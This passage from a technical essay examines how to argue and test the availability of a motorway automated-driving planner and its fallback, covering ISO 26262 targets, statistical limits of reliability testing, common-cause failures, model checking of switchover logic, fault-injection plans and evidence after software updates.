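Some engineers would rather put all their effort into one program, which ISO 26262 allows in principle. A single flawless program is better than any pair with a common fault, and the experiments offer some support for this approach because 6 of the 27 student programs and 27 of the 48 written by AI agents never failed. But all the programs, including those that failed, had passed their acceptance tests, so nobody could have identified the flawless ones beforehand. Using one program also removes the need for a selector and a second team, but developing a whole motorway planner to ASIL D may well cost more than both. The approach is credible for a small lane-holding program but hard to defend for the planner.

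Complete, separately developed driving channels are the other extreme. *The Safety Shell* combines such channels and, in simulated hazardous scenarios, kept the car driving more often than the other two-channel designs it was compared with. According to the same paper, the combination does not guarantee coverage of every shortcoming. The channels cost as much as two or three full driving systems. Coding agents reduce the cost of writing them, but somebody still has to test, approve and maintain each one. The 1986 and NASA experiments suggest an improvement of perhaps 17 to 30 times, or none at all for an unlucky pair. Separate channels may be worth the cost at Level 4, where the car might have to keep driving for a long time, but they seem excessive for half a minute of emergency operation. Schnellbach's book on automotive fail-operational systems likewise finds that such systems seldom need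 full redundancy.

The remaining option is a simple fallback that engineers can verify. A small program gives the carmaker a realistic chance of proving properties mathematically, but the carmaker must actually do so, because the student programs were small too and size alone is not enough. The fallback also has a different job from the main planner. It only needs to work out where the next few hundred metres of its lane go, not which branch of the odd junction the route follows, so layouts that are hard for the main planner may be easy for the fallback. Giving the two programs different jobs probably makes them less likely to fail together than having a second team solve the same problem, though none of these experiments tested this.

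Perception is the weak point because the fallback still has to find the lane and the traffic ahead, and no program that does this at 130 km/h is really simple. The best compromise for the motorway car is therefore a small fallback that runs on its own computer and operating system, has its own sensors, and uses as little learned software as possible.

The carmaker should not claim that the two channels fail independently. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify that assumption at very high levels of reliability. A weaker claim is that the fallback can handle nearly every situation in which the main planner fails. The engineers can test this by collecting the main planner's failures during development and replaying each situation through the fallback. If the fallback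 handles all of 300 separate failures that its developers had not seen beforehand, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail in fewer than 1 in 100 such cases. The sample is flawed, however, because the failures that matter on the road are the ones nobody has found yet.

There is no agreed standard for whether an assessor should accept this. According to Fraunhofer, the working group of The Autonomous called sufficient independence a key challenge in building its recommended architectures, and took up how to argue for it as follow-on work. The group does not appear to have published an answer by December 2026. In the meantime, the carmaker and the assessor have to agree on what is sufficient, preferably before the fallback's developers reuse any libraries from the main planner.

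## Estimating and testing software availability

ISO 26262 gives the carmaker a numerical target for the hardware in the motorway car's two channels. At ASIL D, random hardware failures may violate a safety goal at most about once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). The standard sets no such target for software, even though the planner in the example crashes once in 1,000 hours and its computer breaks only once in 100,000 hours.

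Hardware engineers take failure rates for each part from databases and experience, combine them in a fault tree or a Markov model, and compare the result with the target. Werling and colleagues describe this procedure for BMW's Level 3 system. For software, they relied on the development methods that ISO 26262 lists for each ASIL, because there are "no broadly accepted methods" for validating software reliability statistically.

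A database of software failure rates would be hard to build. Computers of one type fail one by one, so the record of their failures helps to predict how others of that type will fail. Copies of a planner all contain the same faults, and engineers correct each fault they find, so the record soon describes an outdated version. Kölbl and Leue, in *Automated Functional Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Systems*, add that ISO 26262 assumes verification and testing can eliminate systematic faults. The standard therefore does not address intermittent software failures, such as those that occur only when two programs happen to run in a particular order.

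IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard for industry, ties its integrity levels to failure rates. Its highest level corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Werling and colleagues would like a similar scale for ASILs. Such a scale would let a carmaker assign the planner a share of the total risk, but it wouldn't show that a planner developed to ASIL D fails as rarely as the scale specifies.

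### Can software have a failure rate?

In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue that the usual statistical techniques make unwarranted assumptions about software and produce overly optimistic failure rates. They note that DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, also treats such predictions as unreliable. The intuition behind this view is that a program with the same inputs and memory contents does the same thing every time.

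The usual answer is that the randomness lies in the inputs. The road situations the car might meet can be pictured as balls in an urn, where the planner fails on the black balls and handles the white ones. Each trip draws some balls. The planner's response to any given ball is predictable, but nobody knows which ball comes next, so its failures have a probability. The draws form a Bernoulli process if they are independent and each has the same chance of failure. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a 2015 mailing-list discussion, explains that an annex of IEC 61508 uses this model for software that acts on demand, and a Poisson process, its continuous-time counterpart, for software that runs all the time. According to *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, the approach has worked for the protection systems of British nuclear power stations.

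In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replied that Daniels and Tudor's counterexamples do not meet the conditions of the model they are meant to refute. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini argued that misuse of statistics is no reason to give up statistical evidence.

The critics of Daniels and Tudor seem right in principle. A planner can have a failure rate, provided that one also names the roads, the weather and the software version. But a motorway planner meets the model's conditions much less well than reactor protection software, which acts rarely and on a few well-understood signals:

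- **Independence.** The planner calculates a path every 50 milliseconds, and each situation closely resembles the one before. Counting every cycle as a trial would give 300,000 clean trials in just over four hours. Even at face value, this would only show a rate below 10⁻⁵ per cycle, which still allows a failure every 1.4 hours.
- **Memory.** A planner that has run for six hours may behave differently from one that has just started.
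- **A constant mix of situations.** New road markings or a hard winter change what is in the urn.
- **Noticing failures.** A wrong path on an empty road may do no harm and leave no trace.

### How many fault-free hours a claim needs

If the conditions hold and the planner fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, the carmaker needs enough failure-free hours to reduce this chance to 5 per cent, which takes about 3/λ hours.

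| Claimed rate per hour | Fault-free hours | Distance at 100 km/h | Time for 100 test cars, 10 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 300,000 km | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 30 million km | 10 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 300 million km | 8 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 30 billion km | 820 years |

A single failure raises the required test time to about 4.7/λ. If a car fails 299,000 hours into a test for a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the carmaker needs roughly another 175,000 hours without a failure, assuming nobody corrects the fault in the meantime.

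A determined company could demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ by testing, but not the hardware target. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*, reached the same conclusion for life-critical software in general and extended it to fault-tolerant software. Testing each of two channels to 10⁻⁵ and multiplying their rates would get around this limit only if the channels fail independently.

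### Two channels and a shared cause

In this example, two channels each fail 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and 12.5 per cent of those failures come from a cause that disables both, the share that Drago and colleagues assumed. Each channel therefore fails independently 8.75 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. Emergency operation lasts 30 seconds. The car can lose both channels in three ways. The last column is for 100,000 cars that each drive 200 hours a year at Level 3.

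| How the car loses both channels | Calculation | Rate per hour | In the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main channel fails, and the fallback fails within the next 30 s | (8.75 × 10⁻⁶)² × 30/3,600 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | Once in 80,000 years |
| The fallback fails unnoticed during a one-hour trip, and then the main channel fails | (8.75 × 10⁻⁶)² × 1/2 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | Once in 1,300 years |
| One cause disables both | 0.125 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 25 times a year |

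The second row is for a car that checks its fallback only at the start of each trip. If the main channel fails at a random moment in the hour, the fallback has gone unchecked for half an hour on average, which is 60 times as long as emergency operation and makes this kind of loss 60 times as likely. If the fallback went unchecked for 1,000 hours, the rate would be about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is above the hardware target.

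Common causes still contribute more to the failure rate than everything else. Shortening emergency operation from 30 to 15 seconds would lower the rate by a negligible 3 × 10⁻¹³ per hour. A fallback with a tenth of the independent failures would help just as little. To bring the last row down to 10⁻⁸, the carmaker would have to ensure that only 1 failure in 1,000 affects both channels.

This ranking is robust because the proportion of failures with a shared cause would have to fall to about 1 in 12 million before independent failures within 30 seconds mattered as much. The arithmetic is therefore a good reason to spend money on removing shared causes and to test the fallback more often than once a trip.

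It doesn't support the figure of 25 losses a year, or any other absolute figure, because nobody has measured the 10⁻⁵ or the 12.5 per cent for a motorway planner. A constant rate also spreads failures evenly over the year and the map, whereas a software fault causes failures only when and where its trigger is present. All 25 could happen at one junction in the week after a road crew repaints it. The shared cause can also be outside the car. Werling and colleagues describe a car that responds to failed steering control by braking to a stop. On a slippery road, braking is weaker too, so the car may not stop in time.

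The same sum is more useful in another form:

rate of losing both = rate at which the main channel fails × chance that the fallback then fails too

The replay test described earlier measures the second factor. If the fallback handles all of 300 main-channel failures, that factor is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The product is then below 10⁻⁷ per hour, provided the main channel does fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour. Reaching the hardware target of 10⁻⁸ per hour would take about 3,000 failures. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, however, even 300 failures take about 30 million hours to collect. Earlier development versions fail more often and can supply enough failures, but most of these come from faults that the engineers have since corrected.

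### Proving the switchover logic

A carmaker can make much firmer claims about the small program that decides which channel drives. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* describes how Schmid and colleagues verified this logic for a BMW system using model checking, in which a tool checks every state that a model of the system can reach.

The logic consists of seven small state machines spread over the car's control units. Each is starting up, ready, active or passive, and changes state according to the signals it receives from the others. Together they have more than 6,000 possible combinations of states. The model also contained five communication buses and 25 signal connections. Schmid and colleagues wrote the safety goals as logical formulas. These require, for example, that exactly one operating mode is active at any time, that the car never switches back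 and forth between modes, and that a working fallback takes over within 200 milliseconds.

They then checked 48 single faults and 2,256 (48 × 47) ordered pairs of faults. The order matters because losing the steering and then the power supply may call for a different response from losing the power supply first. On an ordinary computer, checking a single fault took about four minutes and checking all the pairs took seven days.

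The check found one error, in which two operating modes became active at once if a communication bus recovered at a particular moment. In the motorway car, two planners could then steer at the same time. Schmid and colleagues call the case theoretical, but a road test would almost certainly have missed it. A conventional failure analysis might have missed it too, because it considers each failure and its effect but cannot follow the billions of possible sequences.

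The proof applies to the model, which is simpler than the car. In the model, all state machines move in step, although real control units do not, and a corrupted message counts as a missing one because other mechanisms are supposed to catch it. Schmid and colleagues partly made up for the first simplification by letting faults start at any time and last any length of time. The model does not cover the driving paths, so the switchover logic would still behave as specified if the planner steered smoothly into a barrier and no check reported it.

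In *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020) presented a design with a main channel, a simpler safety channel and an emergency channel that stops the car without using any sensors. They proved that a model of the design meets five safety requirements. The model includes pairs of faults and some combinations of three.

Schmid (2021), in *Sicherheitsanalysen von Fail-Operational-Systemen für einen Nachweis nach ISO 26262*, builds the BMW proof into a complete safety argument. He draws it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each claim to the evidence for it. The argument needs four kinds of evidence at system level:

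- The redundant channels do not share a cause of failure. Schmid adapted existing procedures after a study of what such an analysis has to provide, and tried the result in a case study.
- The switchover logic activates a working channel.
- The car reacts in time as a failure spreads through the connected programs. For this he extended the model checking from the logic to the surrounding software.
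- The safety goals are violated rarely enough. For this he adapted fault trees from aerospace to systems that change their configuration after a failure, and checked them against Markov models.

A sensitivity analysis then shows which changes would reduce the probability of failure most. Model checking suits the switchover logic, where the aim is to find out whether any error exists, and failure rates suit the hardware. The planner is harder to assess because it is too large to prove correct and has no published failure rate.

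### Calculating with assumed software rates

Kölbl and Leue included a software rate in the calculation anyway. They compared two designs, each with a main computer, a backup computer and a program that selects which path to follow. The only difference is that the selector runs on a separate safety computer in design 1 and on the backup computer in design 2.

They assumed that the main and backup computers each have 10⁻⁴ faults per hour, that the safety computer has 10⁻⁸, and that the perception software fails 10⁻⁴ times per hour. The car notices 99 per cent of hardware faults, and a program copes with 90 per cent of those that affect it. Their tool then searched for every minimal sequence of events that leads to a violation, and added up the probabilities for a one-hour drive with 10 seconds of emergency operation:

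| | Design 1: selector on safety computer | Design 2: selector on backup computer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing controls the car | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Emergency operation is missing or ends too soon | 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁹ |

Moving one small program makes loss of control more than 300 times as likely, because a fault in the backup computer can then disable the car even when its main channel is working. This warning does not depend much on the exact rates.

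The second row does not show how much of the risk comes from leaving the fallback unchecked. With these inputs, the chance that both channels fail within the same 10 seconds is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, so nearly all of the 6 × 10⁻⁹ must come from drives in which the backup had already failed when the car needed it.

Kölbl and Leue also varied the quality of fault handling in design 2. Detecting 99.99 per cent of the backup computer's faults instead of 99 per cent made little difference, because the selector still mishandled a tenth of the faults that reached it. When they also raised the share the selector handles from 90 to 99 per cent, the figure for loss of control fell to 5.6 × 10⁻⁸. This drop looks too large, because the selector would fail on a tenth as many faults as before, yet the reported figure for this cause falls to a hundredth of its earlier value. A result near 4 × 10⁻⁷ would fit the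 inputs better. Either result supports the conclusion that handling a fault matters as much as detecting it.

A larger objection is that the model omits software faults that disable both perception programs. If 12.5 per cent of the programs' failures were shared, they would add 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ to each design's total. This is nearly 1,000 times design 1's total without shared faults, and design 2 would then be only about a third worse than design 1.

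Heinrich, Plinke and Braasch, in *Reliability-based safeguarding of automated traffic systems*, simulate failures and restarts instead of solving equations. Their example has two computers with two programs on each. A broken computer stays broken until a garage repairs it, but a crashed program can restart. The simulation runs through many random histories, which allows for failure rates that change over time and for repair rules that a Markov model handles badly. After 12 months it gives three results:

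| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Share of time in which something works | 99.8% |
| Safety | Share of time in which a second component can also check or take over | 99.7% |
| Reliability | Chance that the system has never failed completely | about 86% |

The first and last rows describe the same simulated systems. They work 99.8 per cent of the time, but about one in seven has failed completely at least once. The share that has never failed completely, 86 per cent, is more relevant for a car at 130 km/h. Heinrich and colleagues consider the modelling more interesting than the numbers in the example.

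### BMW's risk estimate

Werling and colleagues instead measure how often the system misjudges the road when nothing in it is broken. They start from a positive risk balance, which means the car should injure fewer people with the system on than human drivers would in the same traffic. In an invented example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours of traffic jams, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The system's rate has to be lower than this by a safety factor, and the resulting limit is divided among the dangerous situations.

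One such situation is a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the car's own. Suppose that the car meets one every 50 hours, that it always crashes if it fails to react, and that one crash in ten is fatal. If the carmaker allows this situation 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, then

allowed chance of failing to react = 10⁻⁹ / (1/50 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

Showing this for the whole car would take about 2 million encounters without a failure. BMW's engineers therefore test the sensor channels separately, on the road and on test tracks. They build a statistical model of how the sensor errors depend on factors such as speed and rain, then simulate the situation many times with errors drawn from that model. If the risk is too high, they change the design or collect more data.

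The method by Werling and colleagues is probably the most complete one published for a Level 3 car, and it avoids treating the sensors as independent when the same rain affects all of them. But it deliberately excludes coding errors. It counts a missed pedestrian as a measurable uncertainty, but leaves a crash of the planning software to the development methods of ISO 26262, which in the team's experience make such errors rare enough. The final risk figure therefore includes no measured rate for planning software crashes, and a carmaker that cited it as evidence of software availability would be overstating what the method shows.

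### What the log has to record

Even a long driving record can mislead if it counts failures without describing them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, from 2026, examines this for a checker that can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous path. Salako and Muhammad calculated the lowest confidence a cautious assessor could justify from a log that only counts failures, then from one that also records their type.

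A log that records the type of each failure and a log that records only that a failure occurred lead to the same result when there are no failures, but to very different results after one. In one case, the checker failed after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. To regain 95 per cent confidence, an assessor who knew the type of failure needed about 10¹³ further correct decisions, roughly 1,000 times as many as an assessor who knew only that a failure had occurred. At 20 decisions a second, 10¹³ decisions take about 140 million hours. Under weaker assumptions about the checker, no amount of further evidence was enough to regain that confidence.

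Knowing the type of a failure can make the assessor less confident. Suppose the assessor cannot rule out that a good checker practically never allows a dangerous path. If the log shows that this checker has allowed one, it is probably not a good checker. A log that records only "one failure" omits this evidence. When the types are missing, the study's remedy is to calculate the result for every possible combination of types and use the least favourable one.

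Failure-free driving can also be weaker evidence than it seems. If the assessor doubts that successive decisions are independent, confidence rises with the first failure-free results but eventually falls, because a very long failure-free run may only mean that conditions stayed easy. The study's targets are illustrative, so the exact numbers do not apply to a real car.

For the motorway car, the log should record at least which channel failed, whether it stopped sending paths or sent wrong ones, what the checker decided, how long the steering had no valid path, and which software versions were running. Needless interventions are the hardest to identify because when the checker makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so engineers have to reconstruct it in simulation.

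### A test plan for the switchover

Waiting for the planner to crash on its own is a slow way to test the fallback. With fault injection, engineers cause the failure deliberately. They can begin in simulation, repeat the tests on a bench with the car's real computers and network, and then take a smaller selection to a closed track. Each step of the switchover needs its own faults:

| Step | Faults to inject | What should happen |
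|---|---|---|
| Detect | Kill the planner; freeze its calculation but keep its heartbeat going; replace its path with a smooth one into the barrier | The car notices all three in time |
| Isolate | Let the planner wake up a second later and send old paths | The selector ignores them |
| Select | Block the fallback's camera before the planner fails | The car has already detected this and does not treat the fallback as healthy |
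| Transfer | Cut the cable between the computers; corrupt the copied state of a lane change | Only one source steers, and the fallback rejects impossible values |
| Continue | Overload the network and the fallback's processor | The steering follows a new path within 300 ms |

The engineers should record the longest gap between valid paths, not just the average. They should also vary conditions together. Werling and colleagues illustrate why with invented data on a sensor's detection distance. The angle of the other vehicle seemed not to matter in 100 trials that changed one factor at a time, but it did matter in 96 trials that covered all combinations of four factors, especially at higher speed. Similarly, a switchover might work on a bend or under heavy network load but fail when both occur together.

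Engineers can find a dangerous moment in fewer tests by stepping a fault through the software's cycle than by injecting it at random times. Suppose a failure is dangerous only if it falls within one particular millisecond of the planner's 50-millisecond cycle. With random timing, engineers need 149 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of hitting that millisecond at least once. If they move the fault forward by one millisecond each time, they are certain to hit it within 50 attempts. An error that needs two such coincidences, like the bus recovery error in BMW's switchover logic, takes about 7,500 random attempts or 2,500 stepped ones. Model checking can identify suspicious moments, and engineers can then test on the bench whether the real computers behave as the model predicts. On the road, the worst moments include the middle of a lane change and the instant when the car in front starts to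 brake.

**Second faults.** The BMW model has 48 faults, which gives 2,256 ordered pairs of a first and second fault. If each test takes two minutes, one bench can test every pair in 75 hours, or test each pair at ten different timings in about a month. The car doesn't have to complete its original manoeuvre after every pair, but when it can't, it should change to a simpler stop if one is still possible.

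Some faults appear only after the software has run for hours. A program that loses 1 MB of memory a minute and has 600 MB to spare crashes after 10 hours, which no one-hour test will reveal. Engineers should run the test bench for several days without a restart, and should also start the clocks and counters at values just below overflow.

As with the replayed failures, 300 varied tests without an error support a claim that fewer than 1 in 100 switchovers of that kind would fail, and about 3,000 such tests support a claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000. These claims apply only to failures like the injected ones, not to faults that nobody thought of injecting. A carmaker also needs the fault-free hours, because they provide evidence about how often the planner crashes and the injection tests do not.

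### After each update

A software update can make much of this evidence obsolete. The 2026 study on data fidelity limits its results to the time between significant updates or significant changes in driving conditions. If a carmaker updates the planner every three months, the fleet of 100,000 cars collects 5 million hours per version. Without a failure, those hours support a claim of about 6 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, but only by the time the version is due to be replaced. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁸ would also require failure-free driving, and would take the fleet 15 years with unchanged software.

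The same study cites statistical methods for carrying over some confidence from the old version, but they require a good reason to believe that the new version is no worse. There may be such a reason when the change is a corrected check in one function, but probably not when a neural network has been retrained, since its behaviour can change anywhere.

The fault injection tests are easier to repeat. After an update to either channel, the carmaker should at least:

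- run the switchover tests again on the bench, including the pairs of faults
- replay every recorded failure of the main channel through the new fallback
- test each mix of old and new versions that can occur in a customer's car
- repeat the model checking if the switchover logic or its network has changed

Werling and colleagues kept the raw sensor data from their test-track experiments so they could test each new software version on the same situations without repeating the drives. The model checking took more work, because Schmid and colleagues had to rewrite the formulas when the requirements or the model changed.

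Releasing an update to a few cars first limits the damage from a bad version, but it builds confidence slowly. If 1,000 cars receive the update, together they drive about 550 hours a day at Level 3. They reach 3,000 hours, enough for a claim of 10⁻³, in under a week, but the 300,000 hours for 10⁻⁵ would take a year and a half.

### Field data from Level 3 cars

Regulation 157 requires carmakers to monitor their customers' cars. Werling and colleagues describe a team that works around the clock to examine every minimal risk manoeuvre in the fleet. If the manoeuvres cluster on one stretch of road, the company can switch the system off there. This may be the most effective protection against a fault like the one at the odd junction, because the company can act after the first few cars stop, before the fault affects the rest of the fleet.

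The public learns much less. Werling and colleagues report that all parameters of the BMW Personal Pilot L3 are within the expected norms, which is plausible, but the claim comes from the company that sold the system. They do not publish the hours driven, the number of minimal risk manoeuvres or the number of software failures, so outsiders cannot calculate even a rough failure rate.

For others to check a claim about availability, a carmaker would have to publish, for each software version, the hours driven at Level 3, how often and why the fallback took over, the longest time without a valid path, and every case in which both channels failed. BMW's figures would be a good start, but they would come from traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and would provide little evidence of a planner's availability at 130 km/h.
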